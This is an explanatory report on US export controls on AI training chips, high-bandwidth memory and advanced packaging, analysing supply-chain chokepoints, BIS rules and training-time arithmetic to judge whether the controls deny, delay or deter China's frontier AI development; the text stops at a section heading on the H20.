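# Export controls on AI training chips, memory and advanced packaging as a deterrent to acquiring frontier AI models

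## What a frontier model takes to build, and who supplies the chips

Export controls are laws that limit what companies may sell abroad, and to whom. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to keep China from getting the processors that developers need for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and it later extended them to the memory and manufacturing services those processors require. A frontier model, meaning an AI model at or near the highest general capability available at the time, takes an enormous amount of computation to build, which requires specialised chips that very few companies can make. The reasoning behind the controls is that a government with power over those companies can make a frontier model slower and more expensive for a rival to build.

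Strategists call this deterrence by denial. It discourages an attempt by making success too costly, slow or unlikely, whereas ordinary deterrence threatens punishment. If the rival accepts the extra cost and time and gets the model anyway, the controls have delayed the rival without deterring it. Telling deterrence from delay takes some knowledge of what the chips do and where they come from.

### Training and inference

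A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, consists mainly of a very long list of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights. Software feeds the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights to make the prediction slightly better. It repeats this over trillions of words. Developers then add stages in which the model attempts tasks such as programming problems and the software adjusts the weights according to the score.

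Inference is the use of the finished model. The weights stay fixed while the chips calculate an answer to a request. Training and inference overlap, because the later training stages contain a lot of inference: the model has to produce attempts before they are scored.

Engineers measure compute, the quantity of calculation, in single arithmetic operations (FLOP). In January 2025, US regulators chose a training run of 10^26 operations as the level above which the weights of an unpublished model would need an export licence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). An Nvidia H100, a chip released in 2022 and now the common yardstick, performs about 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision usual in training. One H100 running non-stop at that speed would need 10^11 seconds, or roughly 3,200 years, to complete a run of that size. With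 25,000 H100s, the run would take 46 days at full speed, or nearly four months if the chips reached only 40% of their peak.

Developers train frontier models on thousands of processors at once, and the numbers keep rising. According to Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made*, OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, on an estimated 10,000 Nvidia V100 chips, and GPT-4, released in 2023, on a reported 25,000 of the newer A100s. The paper also cites an estimate that about 40% of the growth in training compute came from using more chips, 27% from better chips and 33% from longer runs. A developer short of good chips can therefore compensate, up to a point, by buying more of the weaker ones or training for longer.

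*What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research institute Epoch AI, puts chips and the computing time to run them at 54% to 62% of total spending at the leading AI companies that publish a breakdown. Nvidia's flagship chip sold for $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022. The 2022 chip did seventeen times as much calculation per dollar, so a buyer limited to older chips pays more for the same model, even though each chip costs less.

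### Arithmetic, memory and links

The figure most people quote for a chip is its arithmetic speed, which is also all that the H100-equivalent (H100e), the unit analysts use to add up different chips, measures. Speed depends on precision, and halving the number of bits in each number roughly doubles the operations per second. A speed figure therefore means little without the bit length. The US rules account for this with total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies speed by bit length.

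A chip's speed can depend heavily on its memory bandwidth, the amount of data that the memory can pass to the processor each second. Suppose a model has 70 billion weights of one byte each. To produce the next word for one user, an H100 has to read every weight, which takes roughly 21 milliseconds at its memory's rate of about 3.35 trillion bytes a second. The arithmetic, at two operations per weight, takes less than a tenth of a millisecond, so the processor is idle for more than 99% of the time. Operators avoid much of this idle time by serving many users together, so that they all share each reading of the weights, but every user's conversation still takes up its own memory and bandwidth. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked beside the processor, is designed to deliver data faster and reduce the wait. *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export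 Controls*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars and a big data centre might hold 100,000, so no company at that scale can afford processors that are idle most of the time.

Training a frontier model also requires fast links between chips. The chips work on different portions of the text, and after each step they have to pool their corrections to the weights before any of them can go on, so a training run can't be split into 25,000 separate jobs. A frontier model is also too big for the memory of one chip, so engineers spread it over many, and these pass intermediate results back and forth within every step. Nvidia's link, NVLink, carries 600 gigabytes a second on the A100. On the version Nvidia made for China after the first controls, it carried 400, so the same exchange took 50% longer. Good software hides some of that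 delay by calculating and communicating at the same time.

A chip can be strong on one of these measures and weak on another, and the measures improve at different rates. Epoch AI estimated in a November 2026 data insight, listed in its *AI chips*, that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models through long tasks of many steps) had grown 4.6 times in a year, while arithmetic capacity had grown 2.6 times. H100e is the best common unit available, but counts in H100e miss differences of that size.

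### From a drawing to a data centre

Nvidia designs the H100 in California. Its engineers decide what the chip must do, write an abstract model of its circuits, and use electronic design automation software to turn the model into a physical layout. From the start, they design for one manufacturing process, using a kit of specifications from the manufacturer. Grunewald and Phenicie report that a leading AI chip takes a year or more to design. Nvidia and its rival AMD each employ tens of thousands of people.

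Nvidia dominates this step, though its share depends on what is counted. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025, and that Nvidia accounted for around half of the units and more than 66% of the computing capacity. Older estimates of 80% to 95% leave out Google, which rents out its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) rather than selling them. Google is also catching up. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies TPUs to Google, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with computing capacity equivalent to 2 million Nvidia H100s, double that of the previous quarter. New capacity across the industry has been growing about 2.5 times a year, or roughly 25% a quarter, so Nvidia's share of new chips has probably slipped since late 2025. Amazon, AMD and the Chinese company Huawei hold smaller shares, with Huawei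 at about 6% of chips in 2025.

Nvidia has no factory that could make the H100, so it sends the layout to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a foundry, which manufactures chips to other companies' designs. TSMC prints the pattern onto a disc of very pure silicon 300 millimetres across. It coats the disc with a light-sensitive chemical, shines ultraviolet light through a mask that holds the pattern, etches away the exposed material, and repeats the process for the next layer. This takes hundreds of steps, and a speck of dust at any of them can ruin a chip, so a foundry's profit depends on its yield, the percentage of chips without defects. TSMC makes nearly all of the world's leading AI chips, including those of Google, Amazon and AMD. It makes most of them in Taiwan, although it is building plants in Arizona, Japan and Germany.

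TSMC in turn depends on ASML, a company in the Netherlands that is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Chipmakers need these machines to print the finest patterns, which have features smaller than a virus.

Three other companies, SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, make almost all HBM. They stack thin memory chips and connect them vertically with through-silicon vias. HBM is the most expensive component of an AI chip. CSIS cites an estimate by Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, that it accounts for about half the cost of manufacturing an Nvidia chip. Epoch AI judged HBM supply to be perhaps the tightest limit on AI chip production in late 2025, when a Micron executive described the mismatch between demand and supply as the worst he had seen in 25 years.

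The memory then goes to TSMC for advanced packaging, which joins the processor and HBM into one unit. Packaging used to mean little more than putting a chip in a protective case with connectors, and outsourced semiconductor assembly and test companies (OSATs) still do a great deal of that work. The H100 needs finer packaging, for which TSMC uses a process called Chip on Wafer on Substrate (CoWoS). The processor and six stacks of HBM sit side by side on a slab of silicon, called an interposer, whose wiring is dense enough to carry data between them at full speed. Only five of the six stacks are active in the most common versions of the H100. Epoch AI estimates that logic dies, packaging, memory and the small parts around them cost four large designers a combined total of roughly $53 billion in 2025, excluding the buildings, networks and cooling the chips then need.

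Finally, server makers mount the packaged chips on boards, usually eight to a machine, and put the machines into racks. Nvidia, Dell, Supermicro and many others sell complete servers, and no single company controls this step. The racks go to a data centre, where each chip draws around 1,000 watts. Epoch AI calculates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute produced since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips that China makes for itself. A chip stays useful for frontier training for a limited time. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it.

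### Where the chain is narrow

A step in this chain is a chokepoint if a buyer who loses access to the supplier can neither find another supplier nor build a replacement within a useful time. Many products have a single dominant maker, but that dominance gives no one leverage because a competitor could set up next year.

Chip design is a weaker chokepoint than Nvidia's market share suggests, since Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei all design AI chips too. But Huawei lacks a manufacturer of TSMC's standard. CSIS names only one company in China, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), as potentially able to make such chips at all. Server assembly is barely a chokepoint. The stronger chokepoints are the foundries, memory makers and packaging lines, along with ASML, which supplies lithography machines to chipmakers.

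Entering those businesses takes a long time, and money only partly helps. A newcomer has to learn thousands of small adjustments to hundreds of steps, which it does by making bad chips for a while. Mastering one step doesn't help much, because the slowest step limits output. The best evidence of this difficulty comes from the richest customers. Leaders at most of the big American AI companies have said publicly that they want more chips than they can get. They have hundreds of billions of dollars to spend and no law prevents them from entering these businesses, yet most of them still wait for TSMC's capacity.

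Most of the companies at the supply chain's chokepoints are foreign, which complicates US export controls. TSMC is Taiwanese, SK hynix and Samsung are South Korean, and ASML is Dutch; only Micron is American. A US law that applied only within US borders would cover Nvidia but miss most of the other suppliers.

### The legal machinery

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. Its main tool is the export licence, which a company must obtain before it ships a controlled item. The requirement covers the first export, any later shipment from one foreign country to another (a reexport), and in some cases a transfer between parties within a country.

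The two most relevant entries here on the Commerce Control List, the catalogue kept by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), are 3A090 and 4A090. Both date from BIS's first rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), issued that October. Entry 3A090 covers chips above a set level of performance. Entry 4A090 covers computers and circuit boards that contain such chips, so that nobody can avoid the rule by shipping the chip inside a server. BIS justified the rule by arguing that China was using advanced computing to design weapons, including nuclear weapons, to speed up military decisions and to monitor its citizens.

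How close a licence requirement comes to a ban depends heavily on the policy under which officials review applications. Under a presumption of denial, officials expect to refuse, and most companies do not bother to apply. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh each application on its facts. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, moved one class of chips from the first policy to the second. The bureau expected that change alone to bring about 100 more applications a year.

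Some controls depend on who the customer is. The Entity List names foreign companies and organisations, including Huawei and SMIC, that the US government considers a risk to its national security or foreign policy. A supplier needs a licence to send them controlled goods, and often many other goods too. A listing does not always stop the trade. According to the Congressional Research Service, BIS reportedly licensed more than $100 billion of exports to Huawei and SMIC between November 2020 and April 2021. Other controls depend on how the goods will be used, such as to build a supercomputer in China, or on where a company has its headquarters. The headquarters rule stops a Chinese company from buying through a subsidiary in, say, Vietnam.

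BIS relies on the foreign direct product rule to reach TSMC and the Korean memory makers. Under ordinary export law, a foreign-made product falls under US control if American parts make up enough of its value, in most cases 25%. The foreign direct product rule also covers goods with no American parts if the maker used American technology, software or equipment to produce them. Practically every advanced chip factory uses American machines. In 2020 the first Trump administration used the rule to stop TSMC from making chips that Huawei had designed, and in December 2024 the Biden administration used it to cover HBM from SK hynix and Samsung. The rule works on companies in allied countries because they have American customers and suppliers to lose. CSIS points out that the government does not expect Chinese companies in China to obey it.

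The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has only a few hundred people for this work, so sellers must do much of the checking. A company generally breaks the end-use rules only if it has "knowledge" of the forbidden use, and lawyers argue about what counts as knowledge. BIS also publishes lists of red flags, which are warning signs that a seller must resolve before shipping. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025) added checks specifically for foundries and packaging companies. Like most of the major chip rules, it is an "interim final rule", which BIS puts into force before taking public comments.

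The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which never fully took effect, would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. It sorted countries into three tiers, with close allies exempt, most of the world under quotas, and China and other adversaries shut out. Two days before companies had to comply, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it was rescinding the rule in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). But most of the rule stayed on the books, unenforced, until November 2026, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

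| Date | Rule or announcement | What it did | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | First AI chip controls | Created entries 3A090 and 4A090 and required a licence for China, under a presumption of denial | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| October 2023 | Revised chip controls | Changed the performance test to catch chips designed to fall just below the 2022 line | Congressional Research Service |
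| December 2024 | Memory and equipment controls | Extended China-wide controls to HBM and to more equipment for making HBM and for advanced packaging | CSIS |
| 15 January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Set out worldwide licensing in three tiers, with compliance due on 15 May 2025 | Congressional Research Service |
| 16 January 2025 | Due diligence rule | Added checks for foundries and OSATs that handle advanced chips | Bureau of Industry and Security |
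| 13 May 2025 | Announcement on the AI Diffusion Rule | BIS declared that it would not enforce the rule | Morrison Foerster |
| 15 January 2026 | Revised licence policy | Moved exports of Nvidia H200-class and weaker chips to China and Macau to case-by-case review, on conditions | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 19 November 2026 | Remote-access rule | Required a licence for chips going to data centres that provide large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries; removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule | Morrison Foerster |

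## Deciding how much computing power must be withheld

How much compute a government must withhold depends on whether it wants to stop a rival from ever getting a capability (denial), make the rival get it later (delay), or convince the rival that trying isn't worthwhile (deterrence). People arguing about whether export controls "work" often confuse these aims. If a Chinese company matches an American model a year late, denial and deterrence have failed, but delay may have succeeded.

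Critics and supporters of chip controls sometimes judge them against different goals. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chip controls alone will not prevent China from developing advanced AI, which is an objection to denial as a goal. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that favours the controls, claims that they "delay and degrade" China's ability to train and use frontier models. Both could be right, because controls could slow China's progress without stopping it.

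### What US officials say they want

Three weeks before the first chip controls, President Biden's national security adviser said that the United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies (Sullivan 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). In advanced logic and memory chips, he said, it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". CSIS, in *A Seismic Shift*, interpreted the October 2022 rules as an attempt to "dramatically slow, if not freeze" China's development. Controls that only slow a rival let it reach the same point later, so freezing its development requires much tighter ones.

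By December 2024, delay was an official objective. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) gave two aims: to slow China's development of AI that could change warfare, and to impair its effort to build its own chip industry.

How much compute to withhold depends on which military uses the controls are meant to prevent, because those uses have different computing needs. In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security was worried about nuclear and hypersonic weapons design, electronic warfare, radar and the analysis of battlefield effects. A weapons simulation runs on a supercomputer and needs no frontier model, and a jamming system may need only a small model. The 2024 announcement added dangers more closely tied to frontier AI, such as models that make it easier to develop cyberweapons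 or biological weapons. A limit that stops a frontier training run could leave plenty of compute for the military uses listed in 2022.

The Trump administration's January 2026 licensing policy has the relative aim of maintaining American technological superiority. Under it, the Bureau of Industry and Security caps shipments of each eligible chip to China and Macau at 50% of the number shipped to customers in the United States. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) adds a competing commercial aim of getting the rest of the world to adopt American technology.

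None of these statements is a claim that China will give up. Sullivan did speak of using controls to impose costs, and cited Russia, which he said had resorted to putting chips from dishwashers into military equipment. But Russia was still fighting despite these costs. Sullivan also described a competitor, presumably China, as willing to devote "nearly limitless resources" to overtaking the United States, and higher costs are unlikely to deter such a rival.

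The nearest thing to a threat came in May 2025. *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, reports that BIS warned it might put foreign companies on the Entity List for training certain models on behalf of Chinese parties, even if the companies had broken no export rule. The warning covered models that could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. This is ordinary deterrence by punishment, and it would work mainly on companies outside China with American business to lose.

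Denial is the most demanding aim, since the controls must block every route to the capability for as long as it matters. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* cites the precedent of the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, through which the United States and its allies restricted technology exports during the Cold War. Those controls delayed adversaries but did not prevent them from getting the technology.

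Delaying China's acquisition of frontier models takes a smaller shortage of computing power than preventing it, but a policy of delay needs a purpose for the extra time. FDD argues that the United States can use it to expand allied supply, improve enforcement and deploy its own AI faster. In *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, the International Center for Law & Economics argues that the value of delay depends heavily on whether transformative AI is two or three years away or more than a decade away. A year's delay is worth a lot if transformative AI is close, but over a decade or more China may have time to build the industry it lacks.

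Deterrence requires a rival that knows the cost beforehand and has something better to do with the money.

### How long one training run takes

The length of a run comes from a simple formula:

training time = total operations / (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)

Utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful training arithmetic, is always well below 100%. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, cite tests in which an H100 reached 70% to 75% of its peak on large matrix multiplications alone. In a real run the chips also wait for data, for each other and for repairs, so 40% is a reasonable assumption for a large cluster.

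Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a model xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations in total. This was Epoch AI's largest published estimate in September 2025, when the RAND Forecasting Initiative opened a question on the next milestone, *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025).

An H100 has a peak of 989 trillion operations a second. At 40% utilisation it completes about 396 trillion, so a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations takes 1.26 × 10^12 chip-seconds, or 14.6 million chip-days. The run would take 146 days on 100,000 chips and two years on 20,000.

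| Utilisation | Chip-days needed | Time on 100,000 H100s | Time on 20,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 29.3 million | 293 days | 4.0 years |
| 30% | 19.5 million | 195 days | 2.7 years |
| 40% | 14.6 million | 146 days | 2.0 years |
| 50% | 11.7 million | 117 days | 1.6 years |

Halving the utilisation of a rival's chips lengthens a training run as much as taking away half the chips. A government can therefore lengthen the run by leaving the rival with chips that are hard to use well, for example because the links between them are slow.

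The number of operations is even less certain than the utilisation. Epoch AI based its Grok 4 figure largely on public statements by xAI, which are often vague. Its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, another leading model of 2025, is only 1.5 × 10^26 operations, and it labels that estimate speculative. A run of that size would take 20,000 H100s about seven months. A limit on computing power based on Grok 4 would not have prevented the training of Opus 4.

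The 100,000 chips in the example are also less than 1% of the AI chips in operation worldwide at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates at roughly 12 to 16 million H100e. To deny a large country this run, the controls would have to keep it from assembling even that fraction in one place.

The existing 50% cap limits China's H200 purchases relative to US purchases, not by the computing power needed for a particular capability. Once US customers had received 200,000 H200s, the cap taken alone would allow 100,000 to go to China. Because the H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, the formula implies that those chips could complete the Grok 4 run in five months.

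At the other extreme, the remote-access rule requires a licence when a data centre provides a Chinese company with more than 12 million TPP in total, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That is about 760 H100s, which would take 53 years to complete the same run. A limit so far below the size of a frontier run makes sense mainly if officials expect customers to split their work among data centres or want to restrict smaller jobs too.

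### Why a fixed shortage wears off

Two years on 20,000 chips is a solid barrier only if the developer will always need the same number of operations. Better model designs, cleaner data and better training methods keep reducing the compute needed to train an equally good model. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, and their estimates of its speed vary widely.

The usual estimate is that the compute needed for a given result falls by about two-thirds each year as methods improve. It comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024), which analyzed more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model to scores on standard text-prediction tests to separate the effect of newer methods from that of larger models and more data. They found that the compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months.

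Skill at predicting text is a poor proxy for skill at the tasks people now care about, so newer estimates score models on a common scale built from many benchmarks and compare the compute that earlier and later models needed to reach the same score. These estimates suggest that the compute needed falls by a factor of about 6 each year. The margin of error is wide, partly because the compute used for many recent models is a guess.

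The compute needed to catch up may fall even faster. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) examines how little compute later models needed to match capability levels that earlier models had reached, and estimates that this amount falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. The estimates include gains from whatever a follower can borrow, such as published methods and the outputs of stronger models. They are therefore more relevant to a country under export controls than the 3x figure, but also less certain, because a few models trained with unusually little compute can change the result a lot.

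Even at 3x, a developer that starts a year later with 20,000 H100s needs only eight months to match Grok 4. At 16x, it needs about six weeks.

A sensible developer also wouldn't choose the two-year run. If methods improve 3x a year, it could wait nearly nine months for better ones and then train for eleven, finishing after about 20 months instead of 24. On this simple reasoning, no run should last longer than 1/ln(g) years, where g is the yearly improvement factor. The limit is eleven months at 3x and less than seven at 6x. Epoch AI used a fuller version of this calculation, which included better hardware and growing budgets, to estimate the longest run worth doing.

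Hardware growth also makes a fixed compute target easier to reach. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest data centre could complete that many in a month. He expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to complete more than 225 a month by the end of 2027. Epoch AI dates the first model trained with more than 10^26 operations to February 2025, and projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

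If the computing power needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a government that wants to keep the two-year barrier would have to cut the rival's stock from 20,000 chips to about 6,700 after one year and 2,200 after two. But it can't take back chips it has already allowed to be exported. A fixed limit on the rival's chips can therefore delay that capability, but not prevent it for long.

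### Why it can hold against a moving frontier

The outlook is better if the aim is to keep the rival behind the best model at any given time. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020 (range 4x to 6x). At that rate, a frontier run a year after Grok 4 would take 73 million chip-days, or ten years on 20,000 H100s. Better algorithms reduce the leader's compute needs too, and the leader can use the compute it saves to train a more capable model.

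Suppose that the follower has a fixed stock of chips and improves only through better methods. The time it needs to match the leader's current model is then:

lag in years = log(shortage) / log(yearly improvement)

The shortage here is the leader's training compute divided by the follower's.

| Yearly improvement | Grok 4-sized run on 20,000 H100s, started a year later | Lag with 1/5 of the leader's compute | Lag with 1/25 of the leader's compute |
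|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 244 days | 18 months | 35 months |
| 6x | 122 days | 11 months | 22 months |
| 16x | 46 days | 7 months | 14 months |
| 60x | 12 days | 5 months | 9 months |

The rival's lag grows with the logarithm of its compute shortage, so every further fivefold cut adds the same number of months. Cutting a rival from a fifth of the leader's compute to a twenty-fifth would take far stricter enforcement than the first cut and add no more delay. But if the rival's stock doesn't grow, the leader's own growth at 5x a year turns a fivefold shortage into a 25-fold one in twelve months. If the rival's compute grows just as fast, the shortage stays fivefold, and with algorithmic progress of 3x a year the lag stays at about seven months. So it matters more to stop the rival's stock from growing than to make it small on the first day.

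National totals can mislead because countries differ in how much they concentrate their chips. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15%, a fivefold difference. Yet in its scenario China trails by only three to six months through 2028. American companies divide their chips among many projects, and the leading one has 15% to 20% of the world's compute. China puts 10% of the world's compute into one national effort, so its shortage relative to the leading American project is twofold or less. With no growth in China's stock, the formula gives a lag of roughly four to eight months at 3x a year, close to the group's forecast.

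Blablová and Rahman calculate that the AI chips Huawei hoped to make in 2025 could in theory perform 10^28 operations a year, twenty times as many as were used to train Grok 4. They still doubted that these chips would produce a leading model, because dozens of developers share them, many are busy serving users, and large Huawei clusters have had poor utilisation. A control based on the national total would not account for how quickly this could change if Beijing ordered companies to pool their chips.

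### Experiments, reinforcement learning and users

The calculations so far assume that a developer uses all its chips for one training run, which no company does. Developers first test many ideas on smaller models, and much of that computing happens months before a release. When Epoch AI compared research spending with spending on final training runs at OpenAI and at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, it matched each period's spending to the models released one quarter later. If a developer uses 25% of its chips for the final run, it needs 80,000 chips to train on 20,000.

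A shortage of computing power can slow algorithmic progress because researchers can't test their ideas. In the AI Futures Project's model, a thousandfold increase in first-rate AI researchers, with no extra compute, speeds up progress only 25-fold. That number comes from the group's assumptions, since nobody has run the experiment. But a follower can avoid some of the slowdown by using ideas that others have tested, which the group expects to keep leaking between companies and countries.

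Reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which a model attempts tasks and software scores the results, changes the type of chip that matters. The model writes its attempts a word at a time, so the processor often waits for memory and utilisation drops. If half of the Grok 4 operations ran at 10% utilisation and the rest at 40%, the run would take 366 days on 100,000 H100s, compared with 146 days at 40% throughout. Withholding fast memory would therefore slow this stage, but withholding the fastest links would do little to stop the model producing attempts, because separate groups of chips can do that without exchanging much data.

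Developers also need chips to run their models for users. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate that OpenAI used 44% of its compute for inference. Josh You of Epoch AI told the publication that a run of 10^27 operations would need at least 200,000 GPUs. He estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 at the time, and said that using around half of them for three months "would be pretty irresponsible". A company under export controls must also divide its chips between training and serving users, but it has fewer of them. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) reports that DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, had to restrict access to its models after releasing R1 in January 2025, presumably because it lacked the chips to serve everyone.

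How much computing power a government must withhold depends on which use of the model it fears. Withholding inference chips can limit a rival that wants to run millions of AI workers across its economy or its research laboratories, even after the rival has trained the model. It may do little to stop a small team from using the model to find software vulnerabilities, because the team may need only a few machines. Many military uses will be closer to the second case. An army can also take chips from commercial services, whereas a company would be very reluctant to divert them from paying customers.

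### Large states, small states and groups

A large state with its own AI companies is the hardest target. It can stockpile chips, direct companies to pool them, accept a long and wasteful training run, and pay for domestic replacements. The realistic aim against China is to keep its models behind the frontier. If Chinese developers improve their methods quickly, the controls have to keep widening the chip shortage to preserve that lag.

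A smaller state without a chip industry has fewer ways around export controls. With 5,000 H100s it would need eight years for the Grok 4 training run, and it can't make more chips if sellers refuse. A rich one could afford 100,000, so the main constraint is permission to buy them, and denial could work for as long as the suppliers agree to refuse. Deterrence is also more plausible than with China, because a state that doesn't badly want a model under its own control can pay for access to an American one at a fraction of the cost. US officials often also worry that Chinese companies will use computing power in such countries. The November 2026 rule, whose stated purpose is to prevent this, requires licences for certain chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, National Law Review reports.

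Training a frontier model is already out of reach for a terrorist or criminal group. The training run would take 40 years on a thousand H100s, and 20,000 H100s would draw about 14 megawatts for the chips alone, which is hard to hide. Tighter export controls add very little to that barrier. Such a group would do far better to steal or download a finished model, which it could run on a handful of chips.

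## Writing a performance threshold that chip designers cannot work around

A government that wants to withhold computing power has to tell sellers which chips need a licence. US rules do this by setting limits on numbers from the chip's data sheet. But if one number puts a chip over the limit, the designer can lower that number and keep everything else the customer wants. Nvidia has done this with two successive US thresholds.

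### The 2022 test and the H800

In October 2022, entry 3A090 covered a chip only if its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the operations, was at least 4,800 and its links to other chips carried at least 600 gigabytes a second. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave 300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and 600 trillion at 8 bits as examples of speeds that reach 4,800. Nvidia's A100 only just met both conditions, with 312 trillion operations a second at 16 bits (a score of 4,992) and links of exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

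Requiring both conditions kept the rule narrow. Chips in a large training cluster exchange results at every step, so a chip with slow links seemed poorly suited to such a cluster, and BIS could leave it uncontrolled. Kendler (2022) told exporters in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* that the agency had limited the rule to the items of greatest concern so that it would disrupt trade as little as possible.

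But a designer could avoid the controls by missing just one condition. Nvidia kept the chips' arithmetic performance the same and reduced the speed of their links to 400 gigabytes a second, which turned the A100 into the A800 and the H100 into the H800. The H800 scored more than three times the arithmetic limit, but Nvidia could still sell it to China without a licence.

Buyers of the H800 lost fairly little performance. The H100's links carry 900 gigabytes a second, so the same data exchange takes 2.25 times as long on an H800. If an H100 cluster spends a tenth of each training step on exchanges, the whole step takes 12.5% longer on H800s. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged that some chips the rule did not cover offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model, according to the Congressional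 Research Service.

### Total processing performance and performance density

In October 2023, BIS dropped the link condition, as National Law Review's *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains, and wrote a new test around two measures:

TPP = 2 × multiply-and-add steps per second (in trillions) × bit length

performance density = TPP / die area in square millimetres

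The 2 is there because data sheets count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations. So a seller can multiply the speed on the data sheet by the bit length. If the chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

BIS defined these terms so carefully because companies had told it that they could calculate the 2022 score in several ways. The 2022 text set an operation's bit length by its longest input or output, so a chip that multiplied 8-bit numbers and kept a 32-bit total could arguably count as a 32-bit chip, with four times the score. The new text uses only the inputs to the multiplication.

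An H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, so its TPP is 15,832. Its die measures 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 19.4. The H800 has the same die and the same arithmetic speed, so its TPP and density are the same. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 rule, performs 296 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, so its TPP is 2,368. Its density is 2.9.

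The rule combines the two measures in bands. For chips that makers design or market for data centres, they work like this:

| TPP | Outside entry 3A090 | Lower tier (3A090.b) | Upper tier (3A090.a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,600 | Any density | – | – |
| 1,600 to below 2,400 | Density below 3.2 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | Density below 1.6 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
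| 4,800 or more | – | – | Any density |

Sellers need a licence to export upper-tier data-centre chips to China. They can ship lower-tier chips there under an exception, but must first notify BIS and wait 25 days to hear whether the exception applies.

The density limit is meant to stop designers from splitting a big chip into small ones. If the only limit were a TPP of 4,800, Nvidia could divide the H100 design into four legal chips with a TPP of 3,958 each. A buyer who linked the four would have an H100's worth of arithmetic from the same amount of silicon. But each small chip would still have a density of 19.4, so the 2023 rule puts it in the upper tier.

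A designer has to spread the arithmetic over far more silicon to get under the density limits. Matching the arithmetic performance of one H100 takes 6.7 H20s, which contain about 5,400 square millimetres of processor die, compared with 814 in the H100. Designers can't meet the limits by adding cheap silicon, because the area calculation includes only dies with the three-dimensional transistors of newer manufacturing processes.

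The table still has a gap at the bottom. Splitting an H100 into ten would give chips with a TPP of 1,583 each, which are uncontrolled at any density. But ten small chips need ten sets of memory and many more connections, which probably makes splitting the chip unattractive.

| Chip | TPP | Density | Links (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 2022 test | 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2.0 | Covered | Covered |
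| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2.0 | Free | Covered |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3.35 | Covered | Covered |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3.35 | Free | Covered |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4.0 | Free | Free |

### What the H20 kept

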